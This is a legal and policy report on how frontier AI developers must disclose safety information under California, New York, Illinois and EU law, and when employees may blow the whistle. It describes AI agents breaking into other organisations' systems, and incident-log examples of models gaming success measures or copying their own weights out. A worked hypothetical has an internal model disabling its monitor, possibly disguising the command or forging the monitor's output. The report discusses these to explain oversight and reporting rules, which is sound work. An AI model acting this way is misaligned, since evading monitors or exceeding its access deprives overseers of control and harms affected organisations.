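# Disclosing AI safety information: what developers must report and what their employees may reveal

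## Safety information inside an AI lab and the ways it gets out

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law that regulates these companies sets its own threshold of computing power or revenue. Safety information is the general name for what a developer learns about a model's dangers while building it. Staff test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, watch how it behaves in use, and find weaknesses in the company's own defences.

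For years, American developers could keep most safety information to themselves. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* reports their argument that the companies had only weak duties to inform governments and none to inform civil society, so employees were among the few people who could hold them to account. California, through a 2025 law called SB 53, and the European Union have since begun to require reports. Information also gets out when a government asks for it, when a company chooses to publish it or must tell its investors, and when an employee speaks without permission. These routes became a subject of public dispute in 2026, after OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke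 into other companies' systems and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

### What a developer knows, and who inside sees it

Outsiders mostly see two kinds of document. A system card accompanies the release of a model and describes what the model can do, how the company tested it for dangers and what safeguards it has. A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which capabilities the company regards as dangerous and what it will do, or intends to do, about a model that has them. Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is its Preparedness Framework. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains to lab staff that in California a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine.

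Fewer people see the larger body of records behind these documents. The most familiar are records of capability tests. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's staff tested an unreleased model, Astra, and the company concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the level at which its framework requires safeguards even during development. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The Safety Advisory Group also reviews internal reports on how well the safeguards work, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Some of this may change, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company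 was preparing a new version of the framework.

Incident logs record what models did in use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of what such a log might hold, such as a model that games the measure of its success without doing the task, or one that tries to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company. The engineers who run the monitoring see these events before the people who handle escalation do. At OpenAI, a safety oversight team and a security incident team handle escalation.

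Internal risk assessments draw an overall judgement from the evidence, and many employees may read them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all the company's public models and the riskiest internal ones, unlike a system card, which comes out with one model, and it has to explain whether the benefits justify the risk. Specialists draft it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve it and send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted text, and all staff with ordinary clearance receive a lightly redacted one.

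Security findings circulate more narrowly, since a list of vulnerabilities would help an attacker. They include weaknesses in how a lab monitors its models and protects their weights. Charnock and colleagues cite a researcher from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In security plans from 2024, Anthropic (2026) described clearance levels and permissions for each role, so that employees can access only the sensitive material their work requires.

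The remaining kind is the record of departures from the company's own safety policy, which can be mundane. In October 2024 Anthropic published a short list of its own departures. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and in some tests it had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged the risk minimal. Its current policy lets staff report suspected breaches, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive outside that officer's chain of command, and the board receives a quarterly update.

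Hardly anyone at an AI lab sees all of its safety information. Working at an AI company does not give a person access to all the proprietary information that bears on risk, according to *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the safety group Redwood Research. An engineer who finds an alarming log entry may not know whether managers have already investigated it or what they told the authorities.

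### Why regulators depend on insiders

Outsiders can learn about a model on the market from user complaints, researchers' tests and press coverage, but a model used only inside the company produces none of these. The central argument of *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) is that officials therefore cannot find out on their own which internal models exist, what they can do or what staff use them for.

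A company can use a model internally for a long time before the public knows it exists. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattack, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Models also have fewer restraints during this period. Kwon and Casper observe that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that internal models may have permission to edit code or start training runs.

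A legal power to demand documents is of limited use, because an official has to know that a model exists before asking for its test results. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where the company submits its protocol before testing begins. Where AI laws require regular reports on internal use, as in California, the regulator gets the company's own summary without the underlying data.

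Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since regulators can later hold their published frameworks and reports against them. That seems right, but it depends on someone discovering that a published statement is false. If the model was never released outside the company, that person will usually be an employee or an outside evaluator whom the company let in.

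The people able to recognise a model's risks are often those who helped create it, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. They add that insiders remain valuable even in a heavily regulated field, citing the more than $2.2 billion that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has awarded to whistleblowers since its programme began in 2012. Still, insiders are an unreliable substitute for routine inspection, because an employee has to notice the problem, understand that a regulator would care, and accept a career risk that legal protection does not remove.

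### Why companies hold some of it back

Some secrecy is easy to defend. Anthropic's policy lists four reasons it may redact a Risk Report: legal obligations such as export controls, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The security case is perhaps the strongest. A detailed account of how a monitor catches misbehaviour would help an attacker evade it. Charnock and colleagues note that it might also help a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Commercial secrecy can also serve safety. If a company revealed that it had shifted much of its computing power to internal AI research, its rivals might feel compelled to speed up their own research.

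Other reasons for confidentiality mainly serve the company. Disclosing that a model works for long stretches without human review invites scrutiny from regulators, and it is embarrassing to admit that a safeguard failed its stress test or that staff have no proper channel for complaints. Charnock and colleagues treat these as real obstacles to disclosure. They also cite METR's point that a company that must publish whatever it finds may investigate less thoroughly. This is a public-interest argument for some confidentiality, though it also serves the company.

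Developers often have both good and bad reasons for withholding the same page, which makes their secrecy hard for an outsider to judge. Publishing a failed stress test, for example, shows attackers where to strike and shows everyone else that the safeguards were poor. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish a high-level summary and give the details in confidence to regulators or trusted evaluators. They concede that this limits public embarrassment but cannot stop a regulator from finding the company's practices inadequate. Arguably, the report exists so that regulators can make such findings.

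Anthropic promises to mark every redaction in the public version and to give a brief reason for it. These marks don't cover evidence that was never in the document. When METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic did not ask it to comment on any specific redactions, but the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

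### Authorised, independent and protected disclosure

An authorised disclosure is one that the company makes or approves, whether or not the law requires it. Some authorised disclosures are compelled, meaning that a rule requires the company to report without being asked. SB 53, for example, requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Others are demanded, meaning that an official with the power to request particular information does so and the company answers.

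The rest are voluntary. One example is OpenAI's announcement of its Astra results in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further in February 2026, when they gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) records that they also shared the models' raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts) and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. This is more than most reporting laws require, but the companies could decline to take part next time.

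An independent disclosure is one that a current or former employee makes without the company's approval, whether to a regulator, a journalist, an outside researcher or the public. A researcher who tells an outside evaluator what the company has agreed to share is making an authorised disclosure, which becomes independent if the researcher goes beyond the agreement. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a disclosure was authorised. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI says that the three researchers it dismissed broke clear policies on sensitive information, but they dispute this and one has called the firing a pretext.

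A protected disclosure is an independent disclosure for which the law forbids the employer to retaliate, for instance by firing or demoting the employee. Protection usually depends on who the employee is, what they reasonably believe the information shows, and whom they tell. An employee may therefore be protected when reporting information to a state attorney general but not when giving the same information to a newspaper.

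Information can be confidential without being unlawful to disclose. For example, a lab may treat a test result as confidential even though no statute forbids an employee to show it to a regulator. Confidentiality is a duty to the company that arises from a contract or workplace policy, and the company can waive it. Someone who breaches it risks dismissal or a lawsuit. Disclosure is unlawful when a statute prohibits it, as with classified material or export-controlled technology, and the company cannot waive that prohibition. Trade secrets are harder to classify because the company is free to share them, but an employee who takes them to a competitor may be breaking the law.

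A disclosure can therefore break company policy and still be protected. SB 53, as reproduced by Kodama and Chen, bars a frontier developer from using a "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" to stop certain employees from reporting certain safety concerns to the authorities. A disclosure about a serious danger can also go unprotected. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company that finds its new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks, releases it with flimsy safeguards and misstates the test results. An employee tells a government agency in confidence. Writing in mid-2025, before SB 53 became law, Bullock and Arnold doubted that this employee would have any legal recourse if fired, because it was uncertain that the company had done anything illegal. A year later, in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) still found it unclear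 whether the law protects an employee who reports a grave danger but can't identify a law that was broken.

### The example finding

The rules can be compared by applying them to a hypothetical case. Staff at a frontier developer find that an unreleased model, used only inside the company, switched off a monitoring program during ordinary work. The program watched the model's actions and alerted people to suspicious ones. Nobody was harmed.

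Reporting rules tend to depend on details like these. The model has not been released and no one has been harmed, so no outsider has reason to ask about the event. The model was doing real work rather than taking a test designed to provoke bad behaviour. It may have been evading oversight, or it may have shut down a process that was slowing its task; the finding does not establish which. Inside the company, the event would belong in the incident log and probably in the next risk assessment. If the company promised in its safety framework to keep the monitor on, the event might also count as a departure from policy.

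Four questions then arise under each legal regime:

1. Must the company report the finding?
2. To whom?
3. By when?
4. May an employee report it alone, and would the law protect them from retaliation?

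## What California, New York and Illinois require developers to report

California was the first American state to give frontier developers a general duty to report on safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. New York and Illinois have since copied most of SB 53's wording. Under SB 53, developers must report the worst incidents to the state and publish documents about their models, and they may not make false statements about catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

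### Who has to comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to train one. A company can therefore come under the law when it starts its first training run of this size, before it knows what the model will be able to do.

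Stricter rules apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, publish basic facts about each new model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

Two definitions decide most questions under SB 53. Catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also be doing one of the following:

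- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or acting in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

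A critical safety incident is an event that has already happened. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out of the company without authorisation, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer suffers a "loss of control" over a frontier model, and this kills or injures someone.
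4. A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside any test meant to provoke it, and it must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The qualifiers exclude a great deal. If a foreign intelligence agency steals the weights of a lab's most dangerous model, the developer has no critical safety incident to report unless the theft leads to someone's death or injury. Likewise, a model could escape its developer's control and run on outside servers for a month without counting as a "loss of control" until somebody got hurt. The natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materializes only when the harm reaches the scale in the definition, but the text mentions only "harm", so a regulator might argue for a lower threshold.

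Legislators chose these limits knowingly. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. One change limited certain categories of incident to events that actually cause harm. The part of SB 53 that protects employees kept a slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident than the one companies use for reporting, because it also counts thefts of model weights that cause only property damage.

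Only the deception category can cover a near miss. It is also the hardest to apply, because the California Legislature defined neither "deceptive techniques" nor "materially".

### Deadlines, recipients and contents

In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction.

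The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. If the developer in the stolen-weights case learned that the thieves were about to use the model against a hospital, SB 53 would set no deadline for a warning, because nobody would yet have died or been injured. A responsible company would surely call the authorities anyway.

An incident report can be very short. The state's reporting form has to cover four things:

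- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it involved internal use of a model.

Developers do not have to attach logs or explain the cause, though they may amend a report if they learn more. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but it may choose whether to review those that members of the public submit through the same mechanism. SB 53 gives the office no power of its own to demand the underlying records, so an official who doubts a company's one-paragraph account has no obvious next step under this law.

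### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large frontier developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of the catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally, even if nothing has gone wrong. They must do this every three months by default, but a developer can switch to another "reasonable schedule" without the office's consent by notifying it in writing.

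This clause is the closest SB 53 comes to giving officials information about models that the public has never heard of. Its weakness is that the word "any" requires a developer to summarise only the assessments it makes, without requiring it to make them. That requirement comes indirectly from the safety framework. A large developer's framework must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", and the developer must then follow it.

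An earlier version of the bill would have made these internal risk assessments public. Under the amended bill, developers must send only summaries to the state, in confidence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### What developers must publish

#### The framework

A large frontier developer must publish a framework on its website and comply with it. Besides internal use, the framework must address how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, what it does in response, when it brings in outside evaluators, how it secures unreleased weights and how it handles incidents. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

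SB 53 makes the company's own promises legally binding but sets no safety standard that the framework must meet, which gives the company a reason to promise little. If a framework promises to monitor every internal model at all times, the company is in breach the first time a monitor fails, while a promise to monitor "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break. The rule on publishing changes offers some protection, since it lets outsiders see when a company weakens a promise and read its reasons.

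#### The transparency report

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report contains little safety information. It gives the company's website and a way to contact the company, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and list other steps they took under the framework. A system card that contains all the required information satisfies the requirement.

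To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for any purpose other than developing or evaluating it. A company can therefore use a model internally for as long as it likes without publishing a transparency report. Anthropic used Mythos Preview this way before the public heard of it.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

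#### The ban on false statements

No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about its compliance with its framework. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

This is perhaps the broadest duty in SB 53. It does not depend on death or injury, and on its face it covers a blog post or a chief executive's interview as well as documents the law requires, such as a framework. A company can still comply with it by staying silent about an event, as long as that silence does not make something else it has published misleading.

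### Penalties and enforcement

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to report an incident, failing to publish or send a required document, making a forbidden statement and failing to follow one's own framework.

SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must also report critical safety incidents, but they face no fine under SB 53 for failing to do so. The maximum fine is less than 0.2% of the revenue that qualifies a developer as large. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law has no rule for counting violations, so a long failure to comply might count as one or many.

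The difficulty of detecting violations may hinder enforcement more than the size of the fine does, since California's Attorney General would usually need an insider's help to learn that a report was missing. No other state's Attorney General can enforce a law of this kind until January 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

### The example finding under SB 53

Even if the company whose internal model switched off its monitor is a large frontier developer, SB 53 requires a report only if the model is above the 10^26 threshold. The law encourages reports about smaller models but does not require them.

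Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do not apply here. Nobody gained unauthorised access to the weights, and no catastrophe occurred. A model disabling its own monitor might fairly be called "loss of control", but that category requires death or bodily injury.

This leaves deception. The event involved the developer's monitoring, and the exclusion for evaluations does not apply because the event happened during real work. The company must then establish whether the model used deceptive techniques to subvert the monitoring. If the monitor was using memory that the task needed, and the model ended it with an ordinary command visible in the log, it would be hard to call that deceptive. The case for deception would be much stronger if the model disguised the command as routine maintenance, or forged the monitor's output so that staff believed it was still running.

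A clear deception must be reported only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition of that risk includes evading the developer's control, which favours reporting, but staff would still have to connect the event to a foreseeable disaster with more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. The company might argue that the model was editing routine software on a closed network and that its other safeguards all held. A critic could reply that a capable model that disables its monitor and conceals the fact is more likely to cause a catastrophe in some other setting, whatever its task at the time. It is not obvious who would win in court.

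In practice, the company first decides privately whether the event qualifies. If it decides the event does not, it files nothing, and the Office of Emergency Services has nothing to review. Otherwise, it must report to the office within 15 days of discovering the incident. The 24-hour deadline would apply only if the event also put someone in imminent danger.

The finding might reach the state in a vaguer form through the company's next summary of internal risk. The summary need not describe individual events, so officials might see only a sentence about "monitoring reliability". If the company promised in its framework to keep the monitor running, the event may be a breach that the Attorney General could penalise, but SB 53 does not require a company to report its own breaches. The company would take a greater legal risk by announcing that no model had ever disabled its monitoring than by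 staying silent. SB 53's separate protections for staff determine whether an employee could safely report the finding alone.

### How New York and Illinois differ

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, she had already agreed with legislators to rewrite it. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which she signed in March 2026, replaced the original text with one modelled on SB 53. It uses SB 53's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, and the same thresholds for computing power and revenue.

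The main change is that a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning enough to support a "reasonable belief" that one has. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the governor had proposed California's 15-day deadline, with a report due only once an incident had definitely taken place. Under the final wording, a company cannot delay the deadline by prolonging its investigation. If staff in the example found forged monitoring output on a Monday, and the other conditions seemed to hold, the report would be due on Thursday. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, which leaves a developer more room to argue that discovery came later.

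However, New York's law might not apply to the example finding. It covers only frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York State. Any model on general release would meet that test, but an internal model that only engineers in San Francisco had built and used might not.

Reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement names the developer's main owners and its contacts for official inquiries, and the developer renews it every two years. Large developers together pay the office's running costs.

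The office can write rules, which may matter more in the long run than the shorter deadline. In California, the agency that receives reports has no such broad power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate expressly allowed the office to consider additional reporting requirements, including information about what happened after a critical safety incident. The office might try to use this power to require reports of near misses like the example finding.

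Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says its main duties closely track those of the other two states, with incident reports due within 72 hours. The main new requirement is an annual audit, starting in 2028. A large developer must hire an independent auditor to check whether it has followed the law's framework requirements, and must give the auditor the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor must identify material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to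 the state.

An audit could reveal the example finding even if the company had decided it was not a critical safety incident. If the framework promised continuous monitoring, an auditor with access to the incident log could recognise the lapse as a deviation. The auditor would have to ask for the right records and judge the lapse to be material. Even then, the state might not learn the details, because it receives only the redacted report.

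The table sets out the main differences, using the California and New York statutes and Wilson Sonsini's account of the Illinois law.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from having facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
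| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule |
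| Registration | None | Disclosure statement and share of costs | Disclosure statement and fees |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Law firms describe the Illinois timetable slightly differently. Wilson Sonsini says most provisions start in 2027, which would include incident reporting. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives 2028 as the start date for many of the substantive duties.

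### The objection to separate state rules

Technology companies commonly object that a patchwork of state laws makes them repeat the same work. The trade groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association both opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, although Anthropic supported the bill. Lawyers who advise companies have raised the patchwork problem with each new law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, calls the 72-hour deadline part of "another unique state standard". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". The Trump administration has made a similar argument. A December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the White House has since called for federal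 law to override them.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' laws "substantially harmonized" and concludes that together they amount to a de facto national standard, because developers operate in all three states and across the country. This seems right for incident reports. The definitions match, so a company can investigate once, work to the 72-hour deadline and send much the same short report to each state. The objection that the laws form a patchwork has more force when applied to the Illinois audit, which neither of the other states requires, and to New York's power to add its own reporting rules. If the states use such powers differently, developers will face a real patchwork of requirements.

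All three laws also allow federal standards to replace state requirements. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the federal standard then complies with California's incident-reporting rules by meeting it, and breaks state law if it fails to do so. This could give legal force to federal guidance that is otherwise voluntary.

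The federal standard need not require any report to California, so a developer using this option might report only to the federal government. New York closed that gap by requiring developers to send copies of their federal reports to its office at the same time. In Illinois, a federal standard must also match the state's requirements on risk assessment and independent audits before it can replace them, according to Wilson Sonsini. In July 2026, the firm knew of no federal challenge to the California or New York law, but it thought Illinois's might be more open to challenge because of its audit requirement.

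## What the European Union requires developers to report

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI across the economy. Part of it applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and can be built into other companies' products. The Act calls companies that develop these models and put them on the European market "providers". The strictest duties in this part apply to providers whose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means that the models are capable enough to harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. These providers answer to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

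The EU relies less than California on incident reports and more on documents about each model, which providers must prepare even if nothing has gone wrong.

### Notification and technical documentation

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold or learning that the model will cross it, so this first duty can arise before training has finished. The law firm WilmerHale (2025) notes that a provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also apply the stricter rules to a smaller model because of its training data, its benchmark results or its reach in the EU.

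Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation that explains how they trained and tested the model and gives the results. For a model with systemic risk, the documentation must also describe the evaluations in detail, including any attempts to make the model misbehave. Providers must keep the documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. Dipshan reports in *‘General Purpose’ AI Providers Must Now Comply With EU AI Act* that providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

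### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce their risks and secure them against theft. Providers must also keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", with possible corrective measures. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

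- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act's definition covers many events that California's leaves out. One death is enough, even if the model did not escape anyone's control or help to cause a catastrophe. If a chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide and the user did so, the provider would probably have to report a serious incident under the Act but would have nothing to report under California's law. But all four of the Act's categories require actual harm or an actual breach, so its definition excludes near misses.

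### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how many days "undue delay" allows or what a good risk assessment involves. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies those details. Its Safety and Security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk, and signatories agree to send the AI Office two main documents.

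The first is a framework like the one SB 53 requires. In it, the company explains how it assesses and reduces systemic risk, including when it will run further evaluations and what levels of risk it will accept. The company must also state who on its staff is responsible for each task and estimate when its models will reach the next level of risk. A signatory must give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of adopting it.

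The second is a model report, which the AI Office must receive by the time the model goes on the market. If a company is acting in good faith, it may send an interim version and finish the full report up to 15 business days later. The report must contain:

- a description of the model, including its capabilities, its tendencies and how the company expects people to use it;
- the company's reasons for judging the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which that judgement would no longer hold;
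- the results of its risk assessments and evaluations, and the safeguards it has put in place;
- reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none.

The second item is perhaps the most useful to a regulator. If a company writes that a model is safe because it cannot work unsupervised for more than a day, officials know that evidence of it working longer would undermine the justification. The company must update the report when it has reason to think the justification no longer holds, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models.

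A model report contains much of the same information as a system card, but the AI Office gets the full text, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The public may get a summary, and Article 78 of the Act requires officials to keep the rest confidential.

The Code also turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines, which start when the company learns that its model was involved. Kodama and Chen set them out by type of harm:

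| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to people's health or fundamental rights, to the environment or to property | 15 days |

The rules treat a power cut as more urgent than a death, probably because officials can still limit the damage from a failing grid, whereas a death often needs investigation before anyone can say what part the model played.

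The cybersecurity category goes further than the Act's definition, which does not mention stolen weights. If spies stole the weights of a signatory's most dangerous model, the company would have five days to tell the AI Office, even if nobody had been hurt.

After its first report, the company must send an update at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Kodama and Chen explain that these reports must describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause and list the corrective measures the company took or recommends. The company must keep the records for at least five years.

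### What signing changes

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it.

Article 55 imposes the same duties on Meta as on Google, but signing the Code changes how a company proves that it has met them. A signatory can point to the Code, and the Commission then mainly checks whether the company has done what the Code describes. Missing a deadline under the Code is not automatically a breach of the Act, although it would be good evidence of undue delay. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

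A company that stays out of the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the company's own measures with those in the Code. It also warns that such companies may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. Meta therefore has no fixed deadline for reporting a death, but it should expect more questions about how quickly it would report one.

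### The Commission's power to ask, test and fine

The duties on providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has had three powers that matter for safety information.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

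If a developer's answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the model's ordinary interface or more directly, including to the source code. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its Scientific Panel of outside experts. Earlier in 2026, the Commission could get access only with companies' consent. OpenAI gave it access to a new model, but officials were still pressing for access to Anthropic's Mythos, IAPP reported.

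Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can be fined for breaching the main duties, giving misleading answers or refusing access. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the limit would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) notes. A company might fear losing the European market more than the fine.

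### The first requests

The Commission first used Article 91 in late August 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. It sent one set of requests to developers of the most advanced models, asking about safety and security. According to Mondaq, it sent a second set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

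The Commission did not name the companies it had asked about security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it left some providers out because it had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which draws on reporting by Euractiv.

By October, press reports had identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The questions covered testing by outside evaluators, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

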